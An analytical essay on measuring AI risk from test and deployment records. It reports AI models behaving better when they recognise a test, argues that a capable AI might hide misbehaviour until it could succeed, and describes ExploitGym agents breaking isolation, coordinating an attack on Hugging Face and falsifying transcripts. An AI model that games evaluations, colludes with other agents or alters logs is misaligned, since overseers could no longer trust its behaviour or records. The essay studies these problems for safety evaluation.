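Most methods for judging risk assume that inputs don't depend on earlier results, but attackers adjust each attempt based on what happened last time. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* points out that hacking is well suited to this kind of adaptation because attackers learn immediately whether a break-in has worked. Ransomware alone brings in more than $1 billion a year, which funds many attempts.

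Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that slightly rewording a harmful question, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

The record is even less useful when users share wordings that work. Suppose 10,000 people each try one new wording a day, and each wording has a 1 in a million chance of getting past a system's refusals. On average, someone succeeds once every 100 days. If the first 100 days pass without a success, the log contains a million failed attempts, and the rule of three puts the failure probability below 3 in a million. Then someone finds a wording that works and posts it online. The next day all 10,000 people use it, and it works 80% of the time, so the system fails 8,000 times.

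The record correctly described the chance that a *new* wording would work, but it could not be used to predict what would happen on a day when everybody used the same successful wording.

Tests with ready-made attacks have a similar weakness. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its automated checker with 72 scenarios where the agent reads material containing hostile instructions. The company ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running with the checker. But the company had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who can practise on the newer models.

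An evaluator can learn more by giving skilled attackers a fixed budget, letting them adapt, and recording how long they take to succeed for the first time. She can repeat the test with comparable teams a year later. If the typical time rises from 5 hours to 40 because the software has become harder to break into, that is stronger evidence that risk is falling than any number of failed attempts to repeat an old attack.

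### Behaving better under test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use to measure how well models can tell when they are being tested. It showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked each up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test.

The models' answers were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, so models released since the study may well do better.

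These scores measure how well a model can recognize tests when asked. They don't show whether it would consider the possibility of a test unprompted, or act on it. Asking might also prime the model to suspect a test, or the model might answer dishonestly. The scores also depended on which model had written the real-use transcripts, which should have made no difference but accounted for about 11% of the variation.

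Li and colleagues cite some evidence about unprompted test awareness. In Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which the model said it recognised a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. In several other studies they cite, researchers strengthened or weakened signals inside a model that are linked to test awareness, and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. So at least some models act on the distinction between tests and real use.

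Suppose a system misbehaves in 5% of the relevant situations it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If an evaluator uses tests that the system recognises half the time, she measures a misbehaviour rate of about 2.6%. If she switches to tests that it recognises 95% of the time, the measured rate falls by 86%, to about 0.3%, even though the system is as dangerous as before.

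A frozen model doesn't get better at detecting tests after release unless it has memory or can look up information. So repeating the same tests under the same conditions shouldn't produce a false decline in measured risk, although every result may understate the risk. Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model may misbehave when it infers that nothing real is at stake, as may have happened in Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI attack.

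Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's result with a measure of how recognisable the test is. An evaluator comparing results from two dates can then check whether the tests were about equally recognisable on both. She can also compare tests with real use. If reviewers find misbehaviour in 3% of a random sample of real sessions but in only 0.2% of closely matched test tasks, she has good reason to distrust the tests.

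### Can gradual deployment still teach us enough?

If a system would misbehave only in conditions that neither testing nor real use has yet included, comparing the two won't reveal the problem. This limitation is part of a larger dispute about iterative deployment, the policy of releasing AI systems in steps and applying the lessons from each release's failures to the next.

Its supporters argue that real use exposes failures nobody would have thought to test for, while the systems are still too weak to cause irreversible damage. They expect AI systems to take over a little more with each of many waves of deployment, which lets developers keep learning, rather than one untested system taking charge at a single moment.

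The main objection appears in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post about a book that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. An AI that people can safely test has no realistic chance of overpowering them and can work that out, but a later AI might see that it does have a chance. Good behaviour by the weaker system is then poor evidence about the stronger one, because they face different choices. Critics also expect observed misbehaviour to fall towards zero anyway, which would look like progress, as models get better at recognising tests and developers train away the bad behaviour they can see without fixing its cause.

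Supporters can reply that if each wave differs only slightly from the last, a dangerous tendency should appear in some small form before it can do serious harm. They can also say that if developers refused to learn from deployment, they would have only laboratory tests, which systems can more easily recognise as tests. The critics' best answer is that a system able to judge its chances of success has no reason to act until they are good, so the small early warnings might never come. Engineers sometimes succeed the first time in conditions they couldn't test, as with space probes, but they have strong theories of how their machines work, and the critics argue that AI developers have nothing comparable.

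How much a clean record lowers the estimated risk depends on the kind of failure. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance that an assistant has an ordinary fault that occurs in 1 session in 10,000. After 100,000 clean sessions, that chance is below 1 in a million. Suppose she also thinks there is a 2% chance that the assistant would misuse unsupervised control of a company's accounts, which it has never had. Without that control, the assistant is equally likely to produce a clean record whether or not it would misuse the accounts, so the chance stays at 2% however many clean sessions she observes.

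Developers can therefore learn a lot from deployment about wrong drug advice and badly written code. When a behaviour depends on an opportunity the system hasn't had, deployment helps only if smaller opportunities bring out the same tendency, as supporters claim. Neither side has shown whether this is true in general, which is another reason to give each new power its own small release stage.

### Seven hundred agents, one incident

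In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their failures were clearly not independent. The incident is a poor guide to how often a public product fails, though, because the model that mainly drove it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

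The agents had a lot in common from the start. They were copies of a few models, and many of those that looked for a way to cheat were working on tasks that turned out to be impossible. Once in contact, they also influenced each other directly. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found 9 that had received assignments traced back to a single coordinating agent.

An analyst who treats the 1,200 agents as independent will calculate that 58% of them (700) joined the attack, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 61%. That interval is too narrow, because none or all of the agents might join if the whole test were repeated. The percentage also depends on which agents she includes in the total. The 700 are a few per cent at most of all the agents that OpenAI launched.

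Statisticians correct for shared causes by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give equally precise information:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

*n* is the number of runs, *m* is the number in each group that shares a cause, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two runs in the same group. ρ ranges from 0, where the runs are independent, to 1, where every run in a group has the same outcome. The table treats 1,200 agents as one group. Its last column gives the rough 95% upper limit on the failure rate if none of them had failed.

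| Correlation between agents | Effective number of agents | Upper limit with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 0.001 | 546 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 78% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, removes more than nine tenths of the evidence from 1,200 agents. Adding agents to the same group doesn't help much, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, a million agents in contact with each other provide no more evidence than 10 independent ones. At that same correlation, dividing the 1,200 agents into 12 independent groups of 100 would raise the effective number from 10 to 110.

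Counting agent-hours makes the record look even bigger. If 1,200 connected agents run for a day, they produce 28,800 agent-hours. But an evaluator who wants to know whether such a group will organise an attack has seen only one group for one day.

Correlation can also make risk appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose a company records 700 agents attacking a target in July, all as part of one event, and none in August. If the risk was the same in both months, that event was as likely to happen in July as in August. But a test that assumes independence would count 700 separate events and practically rule out chance as the reason for the drop.

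An evaluator can estimate the correlation if she has many groups. Suppose she runs 100 separate batches of 100 tasks and sees an average of 2 failures per batch. If failures were independent, the variance between batches would also be about 2. If the variance is 10, about 5 times as large, failures are clustering. Her 10,000 tasks then give about as much information as 2,000 independent ones, and ρ is about 0.04. She can't do this with a single incident like the one in July, because there is no second group to compare.

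She should also test whether agents in supposedly separate groups can reach each other through shared software, and she needs logs that agents can't change. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's counts are approximate because some of the communication was missing and its staff had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

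### When rare disasters make up most of the harm

Common incidents produce the clearest trends, but they may account for little of the total harm. Suppose a system causes 1,000 small incidents a year at $1,000 each and has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million disaster. The expected harm is $11 million a year, of which the small incidents contribute $1 million.

If the small incidents halve while the annual chance of a disaster doubles from 2% to 4%, the expected harm rises to $20.5 million even though there are fewer incidents. There is still an 82% chance that the next five years will pass without a disaster, compared with 90% before. By the same calculation as for the earlier sample sizes, an evaluator would need more than 900 years of records at each level of risk to tell 4% from 2% reliably.

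She can't wait for that, but she may be able to measure a step before the disaster, such as a dangerous answer from the model. Angell and colleagues asked five small open models with safety training 313 harmful questions. They looked first at each model's most likely answer, then at 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer on one try | Questions with at least one in 10,000 |
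|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model that looks almost perfectly safe when each question is asked once can thus still have a small chance, for most of the questions, of giving a harmful answer. The exact percentages depend on the software that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of questions even for a perfect model. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the software made this error less often, at least on that model's answers.

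Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make a version of the model that is much more likely to answer harmfully, sample from that, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model is to write it. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered version are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimate for the original is 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000. On their benchmarks, this matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an outside evaluator of a commercial system usually lacks.

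That shortcut estimates the risk of a given question, but deployment also brings questions that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts how risky the worst of these will be from a much smaller test set. It estimates the chance of a harmful answer to each test question, then extrapolates from the ten highest chances to larger numbers of questions.

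The pattern they rely on is easiest to see in powers of ten. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of drawing out a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in questions, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 questions, or a 1 in 460 chance, and about 1.8 for 100,000, or a 1 in 60 chance. Both chances are far higher than that of any test question.

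Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk of dangerous chemical and biological advice across 90,000 questions. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the question-set sizes and models they tried for this kind of misuse, they underestimated the risk of the worst question in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. This accuracy is useful for risks that no ordinary test would detect.

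The method assumes that later questions come from the same source as earlier ones and that attackers don't adjust their questions to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues tested it only up to about a thousandfold increase in scale. With just ten data points, one unusual question can shift the forecast a lot.

The forecast is too coarse to verify most declines. If it gives 1 in 1,000 this year and 1 in 3,000 next year, the difference is well within the method's usual error. Repeating the forecast with the same weights and questions can't show a decline, just as rerunning an old test on an archived copy can't. New questions could change the result, but the evaluator would have to show that she collected them the same way as the old ones. Like the proxies for delayed outcomes, the forecast would miss a patch that makes a dangerous answer harmless.

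Jones and colleagues suggest using the method for live monitoring instead, with the highest risk seen so far indicating how close a system is to its first serious failure. An operator could restrict access when this value rises tenfold. Detecting a tenfold rise requires much less precision than proving that the risk has fallen by half.

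## What do records from real deployments show?

No published study appears to have shown that a frontier AI model became safer in use while nobody changed it. The closest evidence comes from things people have watched for longer, such as old software, approved drugs, self-driving cars and prediction models left unchanged for years. Some of these records show a decline, but usually something other than the risk also changed and could explain it.

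### Do software flaws run out?

A released version of a program contains a fixed set of security flaws, much as a frozen model has fixed weights. If the supply is limited, flaws should become harder to find, and fewer should turn up each year. Rescorla tested this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* with the May 2003 edition of a public database. He followed four operating systems from their release dates and counted the flaws people found each quarter.

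| Version | Flaws found | Average change in the quarterly count from one quarter to the next | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

None of these trends is statistically significant. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. When he pooled all 1,391 flaws, which exaggerates any decline, finding half of them still took about two and a half years. He concluded that the data were consistent with a constant rate of discovery.

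But the data don't show that the rate was constant either. The exponential curves that Rescorla fitted to FreeBSD and Red Hat drop by about two thirds between release and the end of the data. With so few flaws, either chance or a real decline could explain a drop of that size.

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) used a longer and cleaner record. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have always put security first, and counted only flaws present in version 2.3, released in May 1998. They dated each flaw from the project's history of code changes, which let them exclude flaws in newer code. By November 2005, people had reported 87 of these flaws.

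Ozment and Schechter then divided the seven and a half years into two equal periods and counted 58 reports in the first and 28 in the second. The 95% intervals for these counts are 43.1 to 72.9 and 17.6 to 38.4. Because 38.4 is below 43.1, the record passes the strict two-bound test for a decline and supports a claim that the reporting rate fell by at least 11%.

The Laplace test also showed a decline, but it became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. After three years, the same test on OpenBSD showed no reliable trend. Rescorla could follow FreeBSD and Red Hat for only about that long, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The six-year wait is discouraging for AI, since few models stay in service that long.

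More data also made the decline look smaller. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) analysed a smaller set of OpenBSD flaws. Ozment later added a note telling readers to use the 2006 results instead, because they show a later and slower decline than he had first estimated.

OpenBSD was also a favourable case, which is why Ozment and Schechter chose it. If even its flaws had been found at a constant rate, they would have expected the same of software whose developers cared less about security. The decline they found is much weaker evidence about other software than a constant rate would have been.

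Search effort is also unknown because, as Ozment and Schechter acknowledge, vulnerability reports don't include how many people examined the code or how skilled they were. If half as much effort went into the second period, the count would have dropped from 58 to about 29 even if flaws were no scarcer.

Some evidence suggests that counts and effort move together. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and 21 for the web server Tomcat, and found that the number of people fixing flaws changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This may be because additional people found more flaws, or because they joined when there were more flaws to fix.

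The number of flaws found can rise while software improves. In the years after Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014, the developers of the encryption library OpenSSL fixed 91 flaws and made the code much simpler.

### What patching does to the comparison

OpenBSD's developers repaired flaws as people found them. If OpenBSD is the system under study, its decline depended on intervention, as it would for an AI model whose developer retrains it after every failure. A machine still running the 1998 version in 2005, without any updates, had probably become more dangerous, because public sources by then described at least 87 of its flaws. An attacker in 1998 would have had to discover most of them alone.

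But for a frozen AI model that attacks software, OpenBSD is part of the surroundings, so any fall in the model's risk due to these repairs happens without retraining or intervention. The OpenBSD study is therefore evidence that one possible cause of decline operates, though slowly. Half of the original flaws that people reported took more than two and a half years to be found. According to the best-fitting curve, reports slowed from one every 20 days to one every 42, and about a third of the original flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended.

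Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that flaws per million lines of code fell with almost every release, which they attribute to patching. The flaw density of the code added in each release showed no such trend and fluctuated over the 22 years, so there was no sign that programmers had learned to write safer code.

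The latest releases probably look safer than they are. In the OpenBSD data, half the flaws took more than 477 days from release to repair, and a tenth took more than seven years. Many flaws introduced in 2019 would therefore be missing from a dataset that ends in 2020.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The flaw had gone unnoticed for most of the period covered by each of the OpenBSD studies. The model also found a flaw in the widely used video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. If those runs were counted as trials without failure, the rule of three would put the failure probability below about 1 in 1.7 million, but the tools couldn't detect this flaw however often they ran the line.

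Anthropic says many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. The fall in OpenBSD reports therefore reflected what people could still find with the methods of the time. This limitation matters less for a frozen model, whose skill at finding flaws is also limited, unless users keep finding prompts and tools that extend what it can do.

### The quiet months after release

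Software engineers usually expect bug reports to be most frequent just after release, because people find the easy bugs first. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, found the opposite for security flaws. They examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 62% of releases, the time from release to the first publicly known exploitable flaw was longer than the time from the first flaw to the second. They call this quiet start a honeymoon. The median time to the first flaw was 110 days.

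If the two intervals typically had the same length, about 50% of releases would show this pattern by chance. With 700 independent releases, chance would almost never produce a proportion as high as 62%. But successive versions of the same program share a lot of code, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 700 independent releases. The proportion also varied by year, from 49% of releases in 2004 to 71% in 2002.

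Clark and colleagues think that attackers need time to learn how a program works. They note as evidence that 77% of the first flaws found in a release were also present, unnoticed, in earlier versions. Once attackers have found one flaw, they may have the tools to find the next, or the news may attract other attackers. For example, people found 28 flaws in Windows XP during its first year on sale, and 119 in a year about five years later, when its successor Vista was new.

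Growing popularity could produce the same pattern, because Clark and colleagues measured the intervals in days and a program with more users is a more rewarding target. Rescorla noticed that discovery rates in his data seemed to rise at first, and suggested wider deployment as a possible reason.

Either explanation is a problem for a developer who relies on the early stages of a release. More than half of these 700 releases would have passed a gate that required 90 days without a known flaw. The confidence horizon depends on the assumption that risk won't rise in the next stage, but in these releases discovery typically sped up after the first flaw. A frozen AI model could likewise have few incidents in its first months because attackers have not yet learned how to misuse it.

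### Side-effect reports that fade

A drug is in some ways a closer match for a frozen AI model, because its active ingredient stays the same while it is on sale. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to regulators, and the number of reports sometimes peaks a year or two after launch and then declines, a pattern researchers call the Weber effect.

Such a decline in report counts can't show that doctors have learned to use the drug more safely, though that may happen. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* classifies the Weber effect as a reporting bias. It adds that nobody can calculate the true rate of side effects from a US database of these reports, because the number of people taking each drug is unknown.

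The Weber effect doesn't occur with every drug. *Diverging Safety Signals* followed EU reports on three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. Only nusinersen showed the effect, with reports peaking at the end of its second year and then falling by about 16% a year. Reports on risdiplam kept rising, and reports on the third drug, a gene therapy, didn't follow the pattern either. Earlier research had also found exceptions. An evaluator therefore can't correct an AI system's incident record by subtracting a standard Weber curve.

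Even for nusinersen, the reason for the decline is uncertain. Patients may have switched to another treatment, which would reduce exposure, or doctors may have stopped seeing reactions that were new to them. Similarly, users of an AI chatbot might report a strange answer in the first month and ignore the same answer a year later.

The number of reports also depends on whether someone is asking for them. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* explains that company representatives there visit doctors every two to four weeks during a new drug's first six months. If reports drop in the seventh month, the end of the visits may be the reason. The study also had no patient numbers, so it tracked the amount of each drug that manufacturers had shipped.

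In Germany, reports of adverse reactions to medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder rose between 2017 and 2018 and fell between 2021 and 2022. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes the rise mainly to new rules about which reports companies had to pass on. The fall may have happened because people were busy reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines. Neither explanation involves a change in the medicines' safety.

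AI developers have an advantage over drug regulators because they can count sessions and so calculate the rate of reported failures. They still need to know what share of failures users report and whether that share is changing.

### Why Waymo's record cannot settle it

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes how many miles its cars drive. Drug regulators lack a comparable measure of how much a drug is used. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

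Researchers have compared Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers several times as the mileage grew. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of these comparisons. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 55% lower than the human rate for police-reported crashes and 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury. A later analysis of 56.7 million miles divided the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. A separate insurance study of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

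The 80% and 92% figures can't show whether the cars became safer, because one is about reported injuries and the other is about insurance claims. The later mileage also includes the earlier miles, so an evaluator has to subtract the first period to learn whether the crash rate fell. In an invented example, the cars have 7 crashes in the first 7 million miles and 50 in the first 57 million. They therefore had 43 crashes in the next 50 million miles, or 0.86 per million compared with 1.0 before. With only 7 crashes in the first period, chance could easily explain that difference.

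The size of the reduction also depends on which human-driven cars Waymo is compared with. When the insurance researchers compared it only with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. If ordinary cars keep improving, Waymo's advantage will shrink even with no change in its own crash rate.

Better figures for each period still would not show that risk fell without intervention, because Waymo updated its software throughout and expanded into new cities. Disengagement trends are a poor guide to the latest version of a self-driving system for the same reason. Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars had fewer crashes than human drivers over the miles studied, but not that any one version of the software became safer over time.

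*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among recorded crashes, so it doesn't need mileage data. This method can't detect a fall in risk, because the mix would stay the same if every type of crash became half as common.

Independent incident databases cover more companies but have other gaps. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the monthly number of self-driving incidents in one such database barely changed between 2014 and 2025. It also found that incidents per million miles fell by an average of 0.023 a month from December 2020 to November 2024, but the p-value was 0.27, so the decline could reasonably be due to chance.

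The fall would be large if it were real. Over 48 months it adds up to about 1.1 incidents per million miles, against an average of 1.67 for the whole period, which implies that the rate roughly halved. But 23.4 million miles at that average contain only about 39 incidents. By the earlier sample-size calculation, reliably detecting a halving takes about 56 incidents, split between two periods with equal exposure.

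The incidents also happened in several places, while the miles are from California alone. If companies expand elsewhere, incidents in the new cities will raise the calculated rate, because the miles driven there aren't counted. The database also mixes different companies' cars, whose software kept changing, so even a clear trend would not have shown how one fixed system's risk changed.

### Models that stayed the same

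Researchers have tracked the accuracy of some prediction models that, unlike Waymo's software, stayed frozen. Most of the records described in earlier sections show accuracy declining, including those of the model followed from 2010 to 2018 and the hospital model that predicts nausea after surgery.

The satellite-image classifier came closest to improving on its own, but its error rate fell only slightly and briefly. Misreading a satellite image isn't necessarily harmful, so a lower error rate doesn't establish a lower risk.

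These studies are a biased sample. Researchers mostly follow deployed models to catch deterioration, so they choose settings where they expect it and monitors that don't detect improvement. A model that became slightly more accurate by itself would also make a less interesting paper. The lack of such cases in the literature is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

We still have good reason to expect decay, because training fits a model to the world as it was, and most later changes make the fit worse. As the fit worsens, a model that advises doctors will make more mistakes and probably cause more harm. But a model that learned to break into computers by attacking the software of 2025 may be less successful against the software of 2027, which would make it safer.

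The ageing studies hint that, as a model ages, the risk of accidents may rise while the risk of misuse falls. An assistant used for both medical questions and programming could become more dangerous to patients and less useful to hackers over the same year. Web access could reduce both effects, because the model could look up current treatments and newly published software flaws. The prediction-model records don't test whether the two risks move in opposite directions, since those models did narrow tasks that nobody was trying to misuse.

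### General-purpose AI

Hardly any records cover one fixed version of a general-purpose model over time. Developers usually publish safety results when they release a model, then publish their next results about the next model. By then, many users have often switched to the new model, so incidents involving the old one may become rarer simply because fewer people use it.

A developer's successive risk reports are not a time series for one system if they cover different models. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low in July 2026 and the risk from Claude Opus 5.5 as low, a higher rating, in September. We can't tell from these ratings whether Opus 5 itself became more or less dangerous during those two months.

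Public incident databases don't fill this gap, because their entries rarely include a number of sessions and often don't identify the exact model version. Many entries also depend on press coverage. Journalists may report the first few times a chatbot gives dangerous advice but not the fiftieth, which could produce something like a Weber effect. A rise in entries is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from more use, more capable models or more attention.

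Mosk's study of Project Glasswing comes closest to field evidence. It had a comparison group and measured real attacks, but the number of exploited flaws did not fall. The study also measured the firms' software, not the risk from any particular model.

In the clearest measurement of a model with fixed weights, Wei and colleagues found that better instructions alone made a hacking agent much more successful, which suggests that risk can rise without retraining. But that was a laboratory test. Nobody seems to have measured the combined effect of patching and better prompts on a single frontier model by testing an unchanged version against current software with the best prompts available at each date, so it is unknown whether patching reduces such a model's risk faster than better prompting increases it.
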